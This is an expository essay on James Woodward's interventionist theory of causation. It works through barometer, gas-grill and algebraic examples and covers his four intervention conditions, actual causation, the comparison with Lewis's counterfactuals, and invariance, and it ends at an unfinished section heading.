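# Woodward's interventionist account of causation and how people and machines learn causes

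## What a causal claim says beyond a correlation

Interventionism, a view in the philosophy of science, holds that the claim that X causes Y is a claim about what would happen to Y under an intervention on X. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X and is unrelated to Y's other causes. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, set out the view at length in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, though related ideas were already common among statisticians, economists and computer scientists. These ideas are now used in disputes about how people and machines learn causes, particularly about whether a system that learns only from records of the world can learn more than correlations.

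Two features are correlated when learning about one changes the probability of the other. Causes and their effects are usually correlated, but so are many pairs of things that don't influence each other. Philosophers' standard example is the barometer. Low air pressure brings storms and also lowers a barometer's reading, so a low reading is a good sign of a storm even though the barometer doesn't affect the weather.

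### The barometer and the storm

A *variable* is a quantity or feature that can take different values. This example uses three: air pressure (low or not), the barometer's reading (low or high) and the weather (storm or no storm). A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. Here, one arrow goes from pressure to the reading and another from pressure to the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Adding a variable for the metal capsule inside the barometer would replace the arrow from pressure to the reading with two arrows, one from pressure to the capsule and one from the capsule to the reading.

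Pressure is a *confounder* in this graph, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. To see how strong such a correlation can be, suppose, with invented figures, that pressure is low on 30% of days. The barometer reads low on 95% of the low-pressure days and, through error, on 5% of the others. Storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others.

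Of 10,000 days, 3,000 have low pressure. The barometer reads low on 2,850 of these, and 2,280 of those end in a storm. On the other 7,000 days, the barometer wrongly reads low 350 times, and 35 of those days are stormy. In total, 2,315 of the 3,200 days with a low reading have storms, so an observer who sees a low reading should put the probability of a storm at about 0.72. Suppose someone instead clamps the needle at "low" every morning, whatever the pressure. Every day then has a low reading, but the clamp doesn't affect the weather. Storms still occur on 2,400 of the low-pressure days and 700 of the others, or 31% of all days.

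| Needle | Days | Storms | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen to be low | 3,200 | 2,315 | 0.72 |
| Seen to be high | 6,800 | 785 | 0.12 |
| Forced low every day | 10,000 | 3,100 | 0.31 |
| Forced high every day | 10,000 | 3,100 | 0.31 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this contrast, in which do(X=x) means that an intervention sets X to x. P(storm | reading = low), the probability of a storm given that someone *observes* a low reading, is 0.72. P(storm | do(reading = low)), the probability of a storm given that an intervention *sets* the reading to low, is 0.31.

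The arithmetic shows where the gap comes from. Both probabilities are weighted averages of the same two storm rates, 0.8 and 0.1, and only the weights differ:

P(storm | reading = low) = 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.31

A low barometer reading raises the probability of low pressure from 0.30 to 0.89. If someone clamps the needle, its position depends only on the clamp and is not evidence about the pressure, so the probability of low pressure stays at 0.30.

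### Replacing an equation, cutting an arrow

A graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. For that, causal modellers write a *structural equation* for each variable that has causes in the model, with the effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. Let pressure be 1 when it is low and 0 otherwise, and code a low reading and a storm as 1 in the same way. Let U be a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 each day, standing for everything else that bears on the weather. Then the example comes to this:

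- Reading = Pressure, except on the 5% of days when the instrument errs and shows the opposite
- Storm = 1 if U is below 0.8 on a low-pressure day, or below 0.1 on any other day; otherwise 0

These equations have a direction, unlike those of school algebra. The first one cannot be reversed and read to mean that the barometer determines the pressure.

To represent do(reading = low), the modeller deletes the equation for the reading, writes "Reading = 1" in its place and leaves the equation for storms alone. In the graph, the same step cuts the arrow that runs from pressure into the barometer:

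- Left alone: reading ← pressure → storm
- Under do(reading = low): reading = low, pressure → storm

Without that arrow, nothing connects the needle to the storm, so their correlation disappears. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) works out exactly how replacing equations corresponds to deleting arrows in graphs without loops. Such graphs and equations make up a *causal model*, which we can use to calculate both what an observer would see and what would happen under interventions.

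The barometer has no effects in this model, so a second example helps to show how far an intervention's effects reach. *Causal Models* describes a gas grill in which the gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With everything on and the knob at high, the meat comes out well done. If someone then overrides the flame and fixes it at low, this removes the flame's equation from the model. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high, because changes follow the arrows from the flame to the meat and not back to the flame's causes. Someone who merely *noticed* a low flame would also reason back to its causes and suspect that the knob was at low.

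Setting a variable to a value sometimes gives the same result as observing it at that value. If some process lowered the air pressure independently of the other causes of storms, storms would follow on 80% of those days, the same rate as on days when the pressure is naturally low. The rates match because no confounder links pressure to storms in this model. Whether a correlation can substitute for an experiment therefore depends on the causal graph, which the correlation alone does not reveal.

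Quite different causal models can fit the same records. Suppose a person has a long list of barometer readings and storms but has never heard of air pressure. The model with a hidden common cause fits the list, and so does a model in which low readings *cause* storms, with probability 0.72 after a low reading and 0.12 after a high one. More entries in the list would not separate the two, since they imply the same table of frequencies. But if the needle is clamped at a low reading, the first model implies storms on 31% of days and the second implies storms on 72%.

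Conflicting causal models can imply the same correlations even when every variable of interest is on record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a survey by Woodward, gives an algebraic example, restated here with numbers for coefficients. Suppose Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V, where U and V are the influences that the model leaves out. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. The first equation and this new one imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z as the original pair, but they make different causal claims. In the original pair, Y is a cause of Z, and an intervention that raises Y by one unit raises Z by three. In the rewritten pair, Y does not appear in the equation for Z, so the same intervention would leave Z unchanged. Y and Z are still correlated in the rewritten pair because X causes both and U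 is in both leftover terms, where it acts much as an unmeasured confounder would. For an interventionist, the correct system is the one that gets the result of intervening on Y right, and this result is what a causal claim adds to a correlation.

### Why it matters to someone who acts

A harbour master who keeps the boats in when the barometer is low needs only the correlation, because low readings predict storms well and keeping the boats in doesn't affect the needle. The correlation can mislead when the action changes the predictor itself. A harbour master who thought the needle caused the weather, and fixed it at "high" for the year, would expect storms to fall from 31% of days to 12%. Storms would still occur on 31% of days, and the harbour would lose its warning because a fixed needle no longer follows the pressure.

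Mistaking a correlation for a causal effect is easier in medicine and policy than with barometers, because the confounders are less obvious. *Causal Models* mentions a drug for high blood pressure. Outside a trial, education and health insurance influence who takes it, and both could plausibly affect health in other ways, so patients on the drug might do better than the rest even if it were useless. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug wants to know the effect of *giving* it. A randomised trial can measure this because a coin flip determines who gets the drug and who gets a placebo, which removes the influence of education and insurance. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) likewise compares cutting the arrows into a factor to running a randomised experiment, since in both cases nothing else influences that factor.

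### Causes as handles

The idea that a cause is something we can use to change something else is older than the notation. Philosophers call accounts based on this idea manipulability theories, and often describe causes as "handles" on their effects.

R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher of history, gave an early version of this idea in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). He thought that the word "cause" had several senses. In practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, it means something that people can produce or prevent, and thereby produce or prevent something else. A mosquito bite causes malaria in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* retells his story of a car that stops on a steep hill. A passing physicist explains that climbing takes more power than driving on the level, and a man from the Automobile Association holds up a loose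 cable. The driver can do something about the cable, so for the driver it is the cause. Collingwood added that if the driver could flatten hills by stamping on them, it would have been right to point to the hill.

For Collingwood, causes depend on what a given person can do. Popa (2016), in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*, quotes his remark that "for a mere spectator there are no causes". Collingwood held that doctors would reject a supposed discovery of a disease's cause if no treatment followed from it. His view is hard to accept. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, a study of the whole manipulability tradition, replies that a disease can surely have a genetic cause that nobody can treat.

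Douglas Gasking's paper "Causation and Recipes" (1955) used manipulation to explain why causation has a direction. Iron glows when it is hot enough, and the heat and the glow arrive together, so we can't tell from their timing which is the cause. Gasking argued that the heat is the cause because people have a general technique for making things hot, which also makes iron glow, but no general technique for making things glow. Strandin sets these conditions out in logical form and finds that they exclude too much. They require that there be a general technique for producing a cause and none for producing an effect, so no effect could cause anything further, and chains of causes would be impossible.

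The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed in 1971 that p is a cause of q if people could bring about q by doing p, or prevent q by suppressing p. He saw that this was hard to apply to the eruption of Vesuvius, which destroyed Pompeii, because nobody can make a volcano erupt. He answered that the eruption consists of smaller events of kinds that people can bring about, such as stones falling on heads and roofs giving way under a load. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* objects that this works only if the large event resembles the small ones in the right way. Galaxies attract each other as the earth attracts a falling stone because the same law of gravitation governs both, and this resemblance is itself causal and doesn't involve human action. The objection seems right, and it also counts against the later theory of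 Peter Menzies and Huw Price, who in 1993 again tied causes to what a free agent could bring about.

Scientists had fewer doubts than philosophers about tying causation to manipulation. In their 1979 textbook on experimental design, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell wrote that causation implies that "by varying one factor I can make another vary". *Causation and Manipulability* attributes this difference in attitude to different aims. Philosophers such as von Wright wanted to define causation in non-causal terms, and critics judged them by that aim. Cook, Campbell and their colleagues wanted to clarify what a causal claim commits a researcher to, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that "manipulate" is itself a causal word. Scientists also developed the mathematical tools for studying causation. The biologist Sewall Wright worked on causal models in the 1920s, and in 1944 the economist Trygve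 Haavelmo interpreted equations as claims about the outcomes of hypothetical experiments. Pearl built on this tradition.

Woodward brought the two lines together in *Making Things Happen*, which won the Lakatos Award, a prize in the philosophy of science, in 2005. He taught for many years at the California Institute of Technology and then at the University of Pittsburgh, where he is now an emeritus professor. The book keeps the idea that causes are means of changing their effects, but it doesn't require a human to make the change. A natural process counts as an intervention if it changes X in the right isolated way. Woodward also gives up trying to define causation in non-causal terms.

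His *Causation with a Human Face* (2021) turns from what causal claims mean to how people reason about causes and how they should. In *Introduction to Causation With A Human Face*, a short summary, Woodward calls his approach "functional" because it starts from what causal reasoning is for. One main purpose is to find relationships that people can use to change things, and he judges ways of reasoning partly by how well they do this. The theory and experiments on human judgement therefore inform each other. Woodward's example is the psychologist Patricia Cheng's account of causal power, which showed that some patterns in ordinary people's judgements were appropriate, though researchers had dismissed them as irrational. By the same standard, a person who concluded from years of accurate forecasts that barometers cause storms would have reasoned badly.

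## Woodward's definitions of intervention and cause

Menzies and Price, who tied causation to free agents, held that the correlation between barometer and storm would disappear if a free agent set the needle. Whether it does depends on how the agent chooses. An experimenter might check the air pressure each morning and then freely set the needle to "low" if the pressure is low and to "high" if it isn't. With the figures from the earlier example, storms would follow on 80% of the days when the experimenter picks "low" and on 10% of the rest, though the needle still has no effect on the weather. This experiment lacks isolation, and Woodward built his account on isolation instead of freedom. Woodward (2000) described an intervention as an idealised experimental manipulation, and his definition specifies how it must be ideal.

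### Four conditions on an intervention

Woodward always defines an intervention on one variable, X, with respect to another, Y, because a change that isolates X's influence on Y may not isolate its influence on anything else. In his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I stands for whatever changes X, and it must meet four conditions:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
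- M2: I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for those on the route from I through X to Y.

A clamp that slips breaks M1. Suppose someone clamps the needle at "low" every morning, but the clamp holds on only half the days, at random, and on the others the needle follows the pressure as usual. Storms then occur on about 41% of the days when the needle points to "low" and on 12% of the days when it points to "high". Part of the old correlation survives because the pressure still partly determines the reading. (Changes that leave X's usual causes in place, called soft interventions, can be informative too, but experimenters have to analyse them differently.)

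The placebo effect violates M2. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover faster because they expect to. Giving the drug is I, taking it is X and recovery is Y. Here I affects Y through the patients' expectations and not through X, so recovery improves with treatment even though X does not cause Y. Trials give the comparison group a dummy pill so that both groups have the same expectations.

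A manipulation that affects the outcome by another route can also hide a real effect. *Metaphysics of Causation* describes someone testing whether a computer's calculations heat it up. Switching the computer on starts the calculations, but it also starts the cooler. If the cooling offsets the heating, the temperature stays the same, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that calculating produces no heat.

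An experimenter who sets the barometer needle according to the air pressure violates M3, because the pressure then causes both the needle's position and the storms. Using a coin toss each morning to decide where to set the needle would fix the problem.

Switching on the computer breaks M4 as well as M2, because the cooler is another cause of the temperature. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* quotes a broader version of M4 from *Making Things Happen*, which requires I to be statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X. This also covers correlations that no causal link explains. Suppose an experimenter decides months ahead to clamp the needle high for one week and low for the next, and a spell of low pressure happens to arrive in the second week. Neither the clamping nor the pressure influenced the other, but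 the two are correlated over the fortnight, and storms increase just as the needle goes to "low".

None of the conditions requires a person to carry out the intervention. Scientists call natural events that meet the conditions natural experiments. Neuropsychologists, for example, study patients in whom an accident or illness has damaged one region of the brain. If activity in a second region changes in patient after patient, this supports the hypothesis that the damaged region influences the second. But a stroke that cut off the blood supply to both regions would violate M2, because it would affect the second region directly.

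Woodward's account also handles earthquakes more simply because it doesn't require a human agent. Menzies and Price wanted to say that friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Since nobody can move a plate, they appealed, as von Wright had, to a resemblance to things people can manipulate, in their case seismologists' simulations. For Woodward, the claim means that a suitably isolated change in the friction would have changed whether the earthquake happened, even if nobody could have produced that change.

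### Pearl's version

Pearl defines an intervention on X as the step described earlier, replacing X's equation and leaving every other equation alone. His definition includes no separate process I and no particular effect Y. The isolation comes from assuming that the system has *modularity*, which means that each equation represents a mechanism that could be disrupted without disrupting the others.

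In *Critical Notice* (2003), a review of Pearl's book *Causality*, Woodward ranked the book among the most important and creative works he had read on the subject. He still had reasons to want a different definition of intervention. "Every other equation" includes any equation that connects X to Y. A philosopher who hopes to use interventions to explain what it is for X to cause Y should not have to mention the mechanism between X and Y to define an intervention, and M1 to M4 do not mention it.

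Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. Pearl defines the causal effect of X on Y as the probability distribution that Y would have under do(X=x). If Y = 3X + U, where U stands for the influences that the model leaves out, then do(X=2) gives Y = 6 + U, which includes U's contribution. Woodward compares two interventions. Setting X to 2 rather than 1 raises Y by 3 whatever the value of U, and this difference is X's contribution.

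In many systems, the difference an intervention makes depends on the background circumstances, so Woodward defines each causal effect relative to them. In the gas grill described earlier, turning the knob from "off" to "high" cooks the meat if the igniter is on but not if it's off.

### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward uses interventions to define "cause", a word he thinks covers several different relations. X is a *total cause* of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution. By this definition, air pressure is a total cause of storms, but the barometer reading isn't.

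Trouble comes when X affects Y by two routes that cancel. Take these equations:

- Z = 2X
- Y = −6X + 3Z

Suppose Z = 2X and Y = −6X + 3Z. Raising X by one unit lowers Y by 6 directly, but it also raises Z by 2, which raises Y by 6. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = −6X + 6X = 0, so no intervention on X alone changes Y. But if a second, independent intervention holds Z fixed, raising X by one unit lowers Y by 6.

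| Intervention | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X set to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X set to 0, Z fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X set to 1, Z fixed at 0 | 0 | −6 |

X is therefore not a total cause of Y, but it is a *direct cause*. Woodward's principle (M) defines direct causes relative to a set of variables, V. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or Y's probability distribution, while every other variable in V is held fixed.

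The second half of (M) defines a *contributing cause*, which can act through intermediate steps. A chain of direct causes must lead from X to Y, and some intervention on X must change Y when every variable in V that is not on the chain is fixed at some value. Switching the computer on is a contributing cause of its temperature through two chains. It warms the computer through the calculations when the cooler is fixed at "off", and cools it through the fan when the processor is fixed at idle. "Switching it on heats it up" and "switching it on doesn't heat it up" can both be true, because the speaker may mean a contributing cause in the first and a total cause in the second.

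In the algebraic example, isolating the route through Z takes one more step because the direct route has no variable to hold fixed. We can add one, D, with D = X and Y = −6D + 3Z. If D stays fixed while X goes up by one unit, Y rises by 6.

Exact cancellation may be rare, but partial cancellation matters to doctors. In a 1976 example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills can promote blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. The total effect is the change in risk for a woman who might otherwise become pregnant, while only the direct effect applies to a woman who can't.

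Because (M) refers to a set of variables, adding a variable can reveal a cause. In the algebraic example, X is not a cause of Y relative to {X, Y}, since there is no Z to hold fixed, but it is a cause relative to {X, Y, Z}. Baumgartner reports that Woodward later dealt with this by counting X as a cause of Y, without qualification, if there is at least one set of variables relative to which X is a direct or contributing cause of Y.

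The conditions for an intervention apply to all the causes of Y, including any that the researcher has left out of the model or never thought of. Suppose a researcher's model contains only the barometer and the storm. If the conditions applied only to variables in the model, setting the needle according to the pressure would count as an intervention, and the barometer would wrongly count as a cause of storms.

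### Actual causes

The definitions so far concern variables in general, but courts and doctors often want to know whether one particular event caused another, such as whether Jones's smoking caused his lung cancer. Philosophers call this *actual causation*. The standard difficulty is a case in which a backup would have produced the effect if the actual cause had not.

A gunman shoots, and the victim dies. A second gunman doesn't shoot but would have done so, with the same result, if the first had not. Writing 1 for "shoots" or "dies" and 0 otherwise, the equations are:

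- Second = 1 − First
- Death = 1 if First = 1 or Second = 1; otherwise 0

In the actual case, First = 1, Second = 0 and Death = 1. If an intervention stops only the first gunman, setting First to 0, the second gunman shoots and the victim still dies. The death doesn't depend on the first shot in the ordinary way, yet the first shot plainly caused it.

The solution is to combine two interventions. One fixes the second gunman at what he actually did, which was not to shoot, and the other varies whether the first gunman shoots. The victim then dies if the first gunman shoots and lives if he doesn't, so the first shot is the actual cause. Hitchcock (2001) called this kind of connection an *active route*, a chain of arrows along which the later event depends on the earlier one when all variables off the chain keep their actual values.

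Geneticists do much the same thing in the laboratory, which suggests it is more than a trick for getting the right answer. Some genes have backups that become active only when the main gene fails, so disabling the main gene leaves the trait unchanged. To show that the main gene normally produces the trait, a geneticist fixes the backup at "inactive" and then varies the main gene.

This simple test has limits. If both gunmen shoot at once and either bullet would have killed the victim, then holding the second gunman's shot fixed means the victim dies whatever the first does, and vice versa, so neither shot counts as a cause. Later definitions allow some departures from the actual values to deal with such cases. Woodward concedes in his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that accounts of this type handle many of the standard counterexamples but not all.

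### The circularity charge

Critics have long complained that manipulability theories are circular. To manipulate X is to cause X to change, so a definition of causation by manipulation already uses the idea of causation. Woodward thinks the circularity goes further than these critics said, because his four conditions refer to I's effect on X and also to I's other effects, I's own causes and the other causes of Y.

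He replies that the conditions leave out the causal fact under test. To find out whether the position of the barometer's needle affects storms, an experimenter has to know that the clamp holds, that clamping has no effect of its own on storms, and that the choice of position is unrelated to the pressure. These are all causal facts, but someone could know them all without knowing whether the needle's position affects storms. The experimenter then only has to see whether position and storms are still correlated. Something like this must be right, because people do learn causes from experiments, and they couldn't if they had to know the result to recognise that they were doing an experiment.

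Woodward's theory is circular, but it isn't compatible with every view of causes, since it has consequences that other philosophers reject. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, an intervention that made the gardener water it would have kept it alive, so according to the theory the failure to water is a cause of the death. Philosophers who think that a cause must transmit something to its effect, such as energy, deny that the failure is a cause.

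The reply answers the charge that the definition is useless, but it involves conceding that the definition does not explain what causation consists of in entirely non-causal terms, and so is not a reduction. Each experiment also relies on causal knowledge from elsewhere, so the definition can't explain how anyone acquires their first piece of causal knowledge.

Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, agrees that the circle is informative but thinks Woodward gave up on reduction too soon. Hall adapts a proposal by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and a window breaks. To find out what would have happened without the throw, we take the complete physical state of the world at the moment of the throw and change only the small region that contains Suzy, so that she stands there idly instead. The fundamental laws of physics then determine what follows.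 The window stays whole, so it would not have broken without the throw.

No step in this recipe uses the word "cause", which makes it a serious rival to Woodward's view that causal claims can't be reduced. Hall sets aside laws that involve chance, as well as relativity, in which there is no single state of the world at a moment. The recipe also needs a default, here Suzy standing idle, and Hall assumes we already understand what the default is. Because nobody knows the complete state of the world, the recipe is better suited to explaining what makes a causal claim true than to testing one.

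### Comparison with Lewis's counterfactuals

The American philosopher David Lewis published the best-known attempt at reduction in 1973. Like Woodward, he explained causation through counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. In his theory, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. To judge what would have happened without the first event, we look at the possible world that lacks it but is otherwise most similar to ours.

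Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on what counts as similar. Lewis gave the most weight to avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, then to matching actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then to avoiding small, local violations. The closest world is usually one in which history runs exactly as it did until just before the event, when a "small miracle" prevents it. For example, in the closest world where the barometer doesn't fall, the pressure drops as it actually did, the needle miraculously sticks, and the storm still comes.

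A small miracle is much like an intervention because it changes the event without changing the event's causes. Woodward suggests that this is why Lewis's theory works as well as it does, since the ranking picks out roughly the relationships that continue to hold under interventions. Lewis also described the ranking without causal words, which Woodward doesn't try to avoid in his own account.

The two theories can disagree when there are many routes from cause to effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* describes an event C that causes E directly and also through a number of intermediate events, say a hundred. On the interventionist theory, E would still have happened if none of the hundred had, because interventions on all of them leave C in place, and C still produces E directly. On Lewis's theory, E would not have happened if there are enough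 routes. Preventing the hundred events one at a time takes a hundred miracles, while a single miracle that prevents C prevents them all. With enough routes, the world with one miracle counts as closer, and neither C nor E happens in it. The interventionist answer seems right, because the purpose of the question was to find out what C does by the direct route.

Lewis and Woodward also disagree about what would happen if a variable fell within a range of values. Suppose Y equals 3 when X is exactly 1.5 and at no other value, and X is actually 1.5. On Lewis's theory, it is true that if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. On Woodward's, it is false, because nearly every intervention that puts X in that range gives Y some other value, so anyone who relied on Lewis's verdict to make Y equal 3 would almost always fail.

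The philosophers Alexander Reutlinger and Luke Glynn have nevertheless proposed replacing Woodward's interventions with miracles. Glynn would keep the graphs and equations but remove the circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* replies that we can't tell where to put the miracles without causal information. With the hundred routes, for example, the miracles have to break the links *after* C to give the right answer, and we need the causal graph to know where those links are.

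### What makes an intervention possible

Woodward's definitions of total and direct causes both refer to a *possible* intervention, but the intervention need not be one that a person could carry out or that the laws of nature allow. For example, the moon's position counts as a cause of the tides even if the laws of nature rule out any intervention on it.

The moon's gravity causes the tides. An intervention on its pull with respect to the tides would have to change the pull without affecting the oceans in any other way. Pulling the moon away with another massive body would violate M2, because that body would pull on the oceans too. There may be no physical process that meets all four conditions. Woodward argues that the causal claim is still legitimate, because Newton's theory lets us calculate what the tides would do if the moon's pull alone were different. Physicists routinely reason this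 way, as when they calculate how a system would respond to a force that acts for only an instant, although no real force does.

This idea can be generalised in two ways. On the permissive reading, an intervention is possible whenever a modeller can set the variable to a new value and work out what would follow. The demanding reading, which Woodward prefers, also requires a coherent description of a change that meets M1 to M4, and well-grounded science from which we can determine what would follow. Taken literally, the requirement for well-grounded science makes causation depend on scientific progress, but the moon moved the tides long before Newton. The requirement is more plausible if it means that there must be a correct answer about what would follow, whether or not science has found it.

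The permissive reading is simpler and avoids arguments about the word "possible", but it makes the direction of causation hard to explain. Hitchcock pointed out to Woodward that we can rearrange the equation that connects the moon's pull with the tides. We could then "set" the tides to a new height and calculate a different pull, as if the tides acted on the moon. This is a mistake on the demanding reading, because actually changing the tides, for example by building a barrage across a bay, doesn't change the moon's pull. A defender of the permissive reading could reply that the model already has the equation the right way round, but then the direction comes from whoever wrote the model, and interventions don't explain it.

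The readings also diverge over whether the state of the entire universe today causes its state tomorrow, as seems natural to think. Pearl denied this, writing that if the model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". An intervention has to come from outside the system, and nothing is outside the universe. Reutlinger objects that we can imagine a different state today and use the laws to calculate tomorrow's. But the same laws would often let us calculate a different state yesterday, and nobody concludes that today's state caused yesterday's. *Metaphysics of Causation* treats cosmology as the clearest limit on the idea of an intervention, and concludes that Woodward's conditions may be sufficient for causation but are not necessary.

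Quantum physics gives the demanding reading some support. Measurements on two entangled particles give correlated results however far apart the particles are, and a law connects the results. On the permissive reading, we can set one result, use the law to calculate the other, and call the first a cause. But no one can use one particle to change the result at the other, and most physicists deny any causal relation between them.

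In other cases the obstacle is logic or meaning. Suppose researchers want to know whether starting school later improves children's test results after a year of teaching, and that age at the test also affects results. Children who start at six take the test at seven, and those who start at seven take it at eight. No experiment could change the starting age while keeping both the length of schooling and the age at the test the same, because the age at the test is the starting age plus the length of schooling.

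We can define a species variable with the values "kitten" and "lizard", write an equation that connects it to being warm-blooded or cold-blooded, and switch the value. On the permissive reading, being a kitten then causes warm-bloodedness, which some philosophers find obviously true. On the demanding reading, being a kitten is not a cause, because we have no coherent idea of what it would be to turn a particular lizard into a kitten.

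Woodward has given different accounts of what follows when no intervention on X is possible. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, shows that the 2003 definition, read literally, makes "X causes Y" *false* in such cases. In a 2008 paper, Woodward held instead that the claim is ill-defined. Take the claim that every variable causes itself. An intervention on X must not change Y directly, but if Y is X itself, anything that changes X changes Y directly. No such intervention is possible, so the claim is false by the earlier standard and neither true nor false by the later one. The earlier verdict is better for self-causation, but the later one is better for species, because it would be odd to say flatly that being a raven has nothing to do with being black. Baumgartner's objection about mental causes, which belongs with the discussion of rival theories, also depends on which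 interventions are possible.

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin applied the demanding standard to people and concluded that claims about race as a cause lack a clear meaning. Their conclusion is better understood as a request to say what would change than as a denial that race affects people's lives. An experimenter can't change a job applicant's race and leave everything else about that person the same, but can change the name on the application, and with it the employer's belief about the applicant's race. If the number of interviews then falls, the employer's belief caused the drop, which is a clear finding about discrimination.

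The same request is useful even when the variable can clearly change. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman asked in 2008 whether obesity shortens life. People can lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery, and each may affect lifespan differently. "The effect of obesity" therefore has no single value until someone specifies the change.

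## Invariance and the choice of variables

By Woodward's definition, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances. A relationship can meet this weak condition now and fail later or elsewhere, so anyone who wants to use a cause also needs to know under what conditions the relationship holds. Woodward calls a relationship *invariant* under a change if it continues to hold when the change occurs, whether the change is to the cause itself or to the surrounding circumstances.

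### A spring and its limits

To be causal, a relationship has to be invariant under some interventions on the cause, but it doesn't have to be invariant under all of them. Suppose a spring follows Hooke's law and stretches by 2 centimetres for every kilogram hung from it, up to a load of 5 kilograms. A load of 8 kilograms deforms the metal, and the rule then fails permanently. The load is still a cause of the stretch, because the rule holds for interventions that set the load anywhere between 0 and 5 kilograms.

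The rule also depends on *background conditions*, meaning circumstances other than the load and the stretch. It still holds if someone paints the spring or moves it to another town, but not if someone heats the steel until it softens. Woodward calls invariance under changes in background conditions *stability*, and it comes in degrees. Fischer (2023), in *James Woodward*, a review of Woodward's 2021 book, says the practical reason to prefer stable relationships is that people can use them for manipulation and control in more situations.

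A relationship can be stable without being causal. Low barometer readings go with storms in any harbour and any season, but the correlation breaks when someone sets the needle by hand.

Stability also depends on how we describe the cause. The rule "2 centimetres per kilogram" fails on the moon, where a 1-kilogram load would stretch the spring by only a third of a centimetre because gravity is about a sixth as strong. A rule stated in terms of force, about 0.2 centimetres per newton, works on both the earth and the moon.

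Philosophers have often tied causation and explanation to laws of nature, which they took to hold without exception. The rule for the spring has exceptions, and so do most of the generalisations that biologists use. Woodward argued in *Law and Explanation in Biology* that such generalisations can explain things if they are invariant, whether or not they are laws in the traditional sense. In *Invariance*, a later post on The Brains Blog, he places laws at the very high end of a scale of invariance.

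In *Causation, from a human point of view*, Manola and Psillos (2023) retell the 2021 book's example of Larry, a superintelligence who knows the exact causal structure of the world. Larry would have no use for degrees of invariance. People know much less, so they start with relationships that hold locally and refine some of them into more invariant ones. Exceptionless laws, if anyone can find them, are the limiting case of this process.

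### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, points out that a generalisation can have no exceptions and still be fragile, because the small change that would break it happens not to occur. Conversely, the second law of thermodynamics, which says roughly that isolated systems become more disordered, has possible exceptions but is very stable, because it holds for almost every arrangement of the molecules in a gas.

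The paper is mainly about single events. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, and the bottle shatters. It would also have shattered if she had thrown a moment later or in a slightly stronger wind, so Woodward calls the causation *insensitive*. Now suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if Suzy scratches her nose, but not otherwise. She scratches it, Billy throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch, but the claim that the scratch caused it would be puzzling without further explanation. Woodward attributes this partly to *sensitivity*, since the dependence disappears without Billy or his promise. The claim is easier to accept once we explain that the scratch led Billy to keep his promise and throw, because each step is less sensitive than the whole chain.

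The distinction comes from David Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets one candidate a job, which sends another candidate elsewhere. As the effects spread, people meet and marry different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children eventually die, so on Lewis's theory the letter is a cause of their deaths. Many small differences in circumstances would have changed this chain of events. A shot at point-blank range also causes a death, but only remarkable circumstances could prevent that death.

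Some readers will deny that the letter caused any deaths, and others will call the claim true but misleading. Woodward argues only that sensitivity helps explain why people treat such cases differently, and he doesn't try to settle which reaction is correct.

Judgements of stability depend partly on which changes people consider relevant. Economists don't mind that brain surgery would disrupt their generalisations, but they do mind if a change in prices or in what buyers know would. People also seem to give more weight to removing something, such as Billy's promise, than to adding something, such as a steel barrier in front of the bottle. Naming the change avoids this apparent subjectivity. Suppose a gene produces a trait only if the organism develops between 15 and 18 degrees. People may disagree about whether to call that relationship stable, but whether it holds at 20 degrees is a question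 of fact.

### Specificity and proportionality

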